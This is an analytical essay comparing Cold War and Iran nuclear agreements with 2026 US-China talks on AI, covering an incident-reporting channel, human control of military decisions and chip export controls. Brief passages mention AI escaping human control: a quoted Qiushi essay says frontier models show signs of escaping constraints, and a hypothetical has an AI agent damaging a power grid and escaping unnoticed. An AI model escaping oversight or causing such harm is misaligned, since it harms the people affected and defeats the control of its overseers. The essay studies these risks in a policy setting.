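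Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with their own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with them. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied for years that the radar was a violation, then admitted it in 1989. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would have permitted far more testing of space-based defences. The treaty survived even though both states stretched its rules, because either could have answered a serious breach with more missiles.

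By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia could not afford another arms race. In December President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the danger of missiles from hostile states such as North Korea and Iran. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled weapons designed to get around American defences.

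The treaty fits the argument that easy exit becomes dangerous once one side is much stronger. It lasted while leaving would have harmed both states, and the United States left when Russia could do little in response. But Russia's weakness did not make the withdrawal inevitable, since Bush gave notice ten years after the Soviet collapse and the Clinton administration had kept the treaty for two terms. The withdrawal is closer to Patell and Guest's type-shift problem, because the American government's aims had changed. It also did not put Russia at America's mercy, since a few dozen interceptors could not stop thousands of warheads.

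### The Iran deal and a penalty that ran one way

In July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear deal with a far stronger group of countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to keep about 6,100 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, the others lifted sanctions. The limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

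Iran's opponents feared that it would build a bomb in secret, or wait for important limits to end, as they were due to after ten to 15 years. Critics in Washington expected Iran to use those years to get richer and arm its allies in the region. This was the problem of the closing window, and here the weaker state was the one that could gain by waiting. Iran feared that after it dismantled its equipment, Washington would restore the sanctions anyway.

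The snapback clause dealt with only one of these fears. Any participant could tell the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. Unless the council voted within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they would return. A permanent member could veto that vote, so the United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone, and Russia and China couldn't stop it. The United States faced no comparable penalty if it broke the deal. Iran could respond only by ceasing to keep its own promises, which would expose it to the snapback.

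The United States left the deal in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. A year later Iran began exceeding them in steps, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% typical of weapons. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback, but most of the council refused to recognise the attempt because Washington had already left the deal. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran accused the inspectors of helping the attackers and suspended cooperation with them. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Iran, Russia and China denied that this was lawful. Iran's nuclear ambitions were still on the agenda when Trump met Xi in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders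 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The clause worked as designed, restoring a penalty over the objections of two great powers ten years after it was written. But an automatic penalty does little to protect the weaker party if it applies only to that party. An AI agreement meant to reassure China would need a penalty that fell on the United States, which Patell and Guest's escrow is meant to provide. China could reasonably doubt that the United States would agree to one, since it left the Iran deal without penalty.

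### How the cases differ from AI

All four agreements covered objects that were slow to make and hard to hide. The leading state also gave up less than it would by accepting a limit on AI.

| Agreement | What the other side had to watch | Likely warning of a breach | What the leader would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Mines, reactors and processing plants | Years | A monopoly that was bound to end |
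| Washington Naval Treaty | Shipyards | About three years for each ship | Ships that Congress might not have funded |
| ABM Treaty | Interceptor sites and large radars | Several years | A defence that could not stop a full attack |
| Iran deal | Centrifuges and uranium | About a year | Pressure from sanctions |
| A limit on AI | Chips, and what they compute | Perhaps weeks or months | A technology that may drive much of its economy |

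A year's warning was enough for Iran's opponents to argue, impose sanctions or prepare an attack, but a fast-growing AI lead would leave much less time. Giving up battleships saved money because they earned none, whereas a strict limit on AI would cost American companies the money they make from the same models that worry China. The nuclear negotiators of 1946 could talk for six months without the United States acquiring a new kind of weapon, but an AI lead might grow a good deal during talks of that length.

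In some respects, limits on AI are easier to negotiate than limits on earlier weapons. Inspectors might learn to check a computation without seeing its contents, whereas they could not check a missile factory without seeing inside it. A shared fear of losing control of AI also gives the leading state a reason to accept limits, one the United States did not have in the battleship negotiations of 1921.

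The choice of cases can mislead too. Historians remember agreements that states signed and a few spectacular failures, but not the many occasions when a government saw no point in proposing anything. Suppose power is shifting gradually in 50 rivalries and suddenly in another 50. States sign agreements in 40 of the gradual cases, and 30 of these last. They sign in five of the sudden cases, and one lasts. Someone who studies only the signed agreements will find that 31 out of 45, or 69%, lasted. Yet only 2% of the rivalries with a sudden shift, the kind people fear from AI, produced a lasting agreement.

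A different choice of cases would give a different picture. Supporters of a joint AI project cite Intelsat, a more hopeful case in which every party expected the leader's advantage to shrink. The four cases here are less hopeful, because each is famous partly for the dispute over it. The United States took part in all of them, so they show more about how it negotiates than about how China does. It is also unclear what counts as success. The ABM Treaty ended in withdrawal, but it limited missile defences for 30 years, through several crises, and that may be as much as any agreement on AI could realistically achieve.

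### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold a new round of talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Stanford's DigiChina project asked specialists about that summit for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and they were unsure how much its new channels would achieve.

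Each side suspected the other's reasons for talking. Former American officials argued that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted a meeting on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected it to tighten its controls regardless. A Chinese delegate who had read the former officials' remarks would have good reason to reveal as little as possible. A loosely run exchange about safety could reveal a good deal even without the codebreakers Hughes needed to learn what Japan was thinking.

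The US-China talks on AI grew out of trade negotiations in New York in September, where, according to CCTV News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng first discussed AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system there for AI incidents that threatened national security. Xi made a state visit to Washington days later, and at the end of it both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

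The American and Chinese announcements differed slightly. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and that the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, used "AI" throughout and put the exchange in November. The difference in wording is trivial, but the channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings.

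More seriously, neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, the governments had still not made public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

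The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes bold joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for starting small, because the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to.

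### Shenzhen, and the week before it

Bessent said what Washington wanted from the next round on 10 November. He hoped the two sides would share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

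On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Renting had let Chinese developers use chips they could not buy. The H200 remained the best Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence, though Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips.

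The timing has more than one possible explanation. A negotiator may tighten a restriction to have something to trade, as the American missile defence programme gave Moscow a reason to bargain, though there is no sign that Washington offered to relax the new rules in return for anything. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved after the meeting. Domestic politics may also have played a part, since Bessent had said openly that his department and the Commerce Department differed over chip restrictions.

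Trump and Xi met on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but "didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reported. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. This is a small change in his position, but it doesn't yet commit either country to anything.

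The understanding on military decisions is more specific. Bessent announced it the next day, in several versions. He said first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the others would do so only if a state regarded that strike as major. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee judgement, since an officer who has to approve 1,000 targets chosen by AI in an eight-hour shift has less than 30 seconds for each.

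The Chinese accounts differ in emphasis. Xinhua's Russian-language service reported that Xi called on both countries to prevent the risks of AI and keep it under human control at all times. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) calls a relationship of "strategic stability". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by late November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

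It is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place in November. When asked on 8 October for the date, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman referred reporters to the responsible department, according to Beijing Daily. The session was still due on 17 November. The leaders discussed AI on 19 November, and Bessent had said their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count that discussion as the promised exchange. By early December there was no public report of a separate session or of any exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

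### What each government says it wants

The American government's stated aim is to stay ahead in AI. In the interview where he described the military understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he opposed, and would not allow, strong regulations meant to control and suppress superintelligence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had welcomed the September dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan.

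Chinese officials call for more international governance of AI, with the United Nations at the centre. A Foreign Ministry spokesman repeated this in September and promised to continue the talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language service. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. At its annual AI conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. When reporters asked in November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, a spokeswoman said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles, according to China News Service.

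Warnings about AI's dangers have also become stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calling this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

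An American sceptic can answer that a trailing state would say all this whether or not it believed it. Alarm about an intelligence explosion helps the country that is less likely to start one first, and a UN body in which developing countries had most of the votes could slow American companies more than Chinese ones. In 2026 the leading state fears an international authority with a hostile majority, as the trailing state did in 1946. The sceptic can also point out that none of these statements includes an offer to limit China's own models or allow inspections of its data centres.

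The strongest reply is that if the party wants its officials to build AI as fast as possible, it has little to gain by frightening them in its main theory journal. That makes the essay better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreign diplomats would be. China's objection to exclusive circles also has merit. Within a week, the United States signed a supply agreement with nine other countries, restricted China's access to chips and proposed cooperation on safety. Washington could easily test China's sincerity by offering to accept modest inspections if China did the same, but it has made no such offer in public.

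### Accidents or the balance of power

Nearly everything the United States and China agreed on in 2026 concerns accidents and misunderstandings. The United States unilaterally adopted the measures that affect how strong each country will be.

| Measure in 2026 | Effect on accidents | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Could stop a country from mistaking an accident for an attack | None directly |
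| Exchange of testing methods | Could help both countries find dangerous models before release | Little, unless the tests reveal how capable a model is |
| People involved in major military operations | Makes it less likely that a machine starts a war | Small, since the leader gives up some speed |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Depends on a definition | Depends on a definition |
| Chip controls of 16 November | None | Slows the trailing state |
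| Supply agreement with nine countries | None | Strengthens the leader's side |

The incident channel could still matter a great deal in a crisis. Suppose an AI agent from one country damages a power grid in the other, and the victim thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If a government would always send a prompt warning after an accident, but an attacker would do so only 40% of the time, a warning lowers the chance that the damage was an attack from 50% to about 29%. If an attacker would always pretend that it was an accident, the victim learns nothing from the warning. The channel therefore helps most when the warning comes early enough to ruin a surprise attack, or comes with evidence that would be hard to fake. But once warnings are routine, a government that sends none looks guilty, even if it is silent only because it does not yet know that one of its country's AI systems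 has escaped.

The military understanding comes closest to limiting the leader's strength, because the state with the better AI gains most from letting it act faster than people can. But the leader could keep the rule and still use AI to find submarines, design interceptors or plan a disarming strike, as long as a person gave the final order. The understanding would protect China against an American machine acting on its own, but it would not make China's missiles any safer from a strike ordered by an American president.

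Nothing agreed in Washington or Shenzhen would prevent the sudden loss of strength that leads the trailing state to attack in the four-period example. The chip controls might make that loss larger. If they also convince Beijing that its decline will be permanent, they give it more reason to act early.

Agreements to prevent accidents have come before agreements to limit arms. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1971 they promised to notify each other of any accidental or unauthorised launch or explosion that could start a nuclear war, and they signed the ABM Treaty eight months later. Between 1963 and 1972, officials learned to discuss dangerous subjects without revealing too much, a habit Kelly and colleagues want to create for AI. The Soviet Union also built an arsenal as large as America's over the same period,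 so by 1972 each country had weapons the other wanted it to limit.

China trails in AI, but it can bargain with its supply of many of the rare earths that American manufacturers need. At Shenzhen, the disputes over rare earths and chips both remained unresolved. A deal that traded rare earths for chips, with inspections of how the chips were used, would be the first in this series of summits to affect the balance of power. It would also raise the problems of verification, order and exit that the incident channel avoids.
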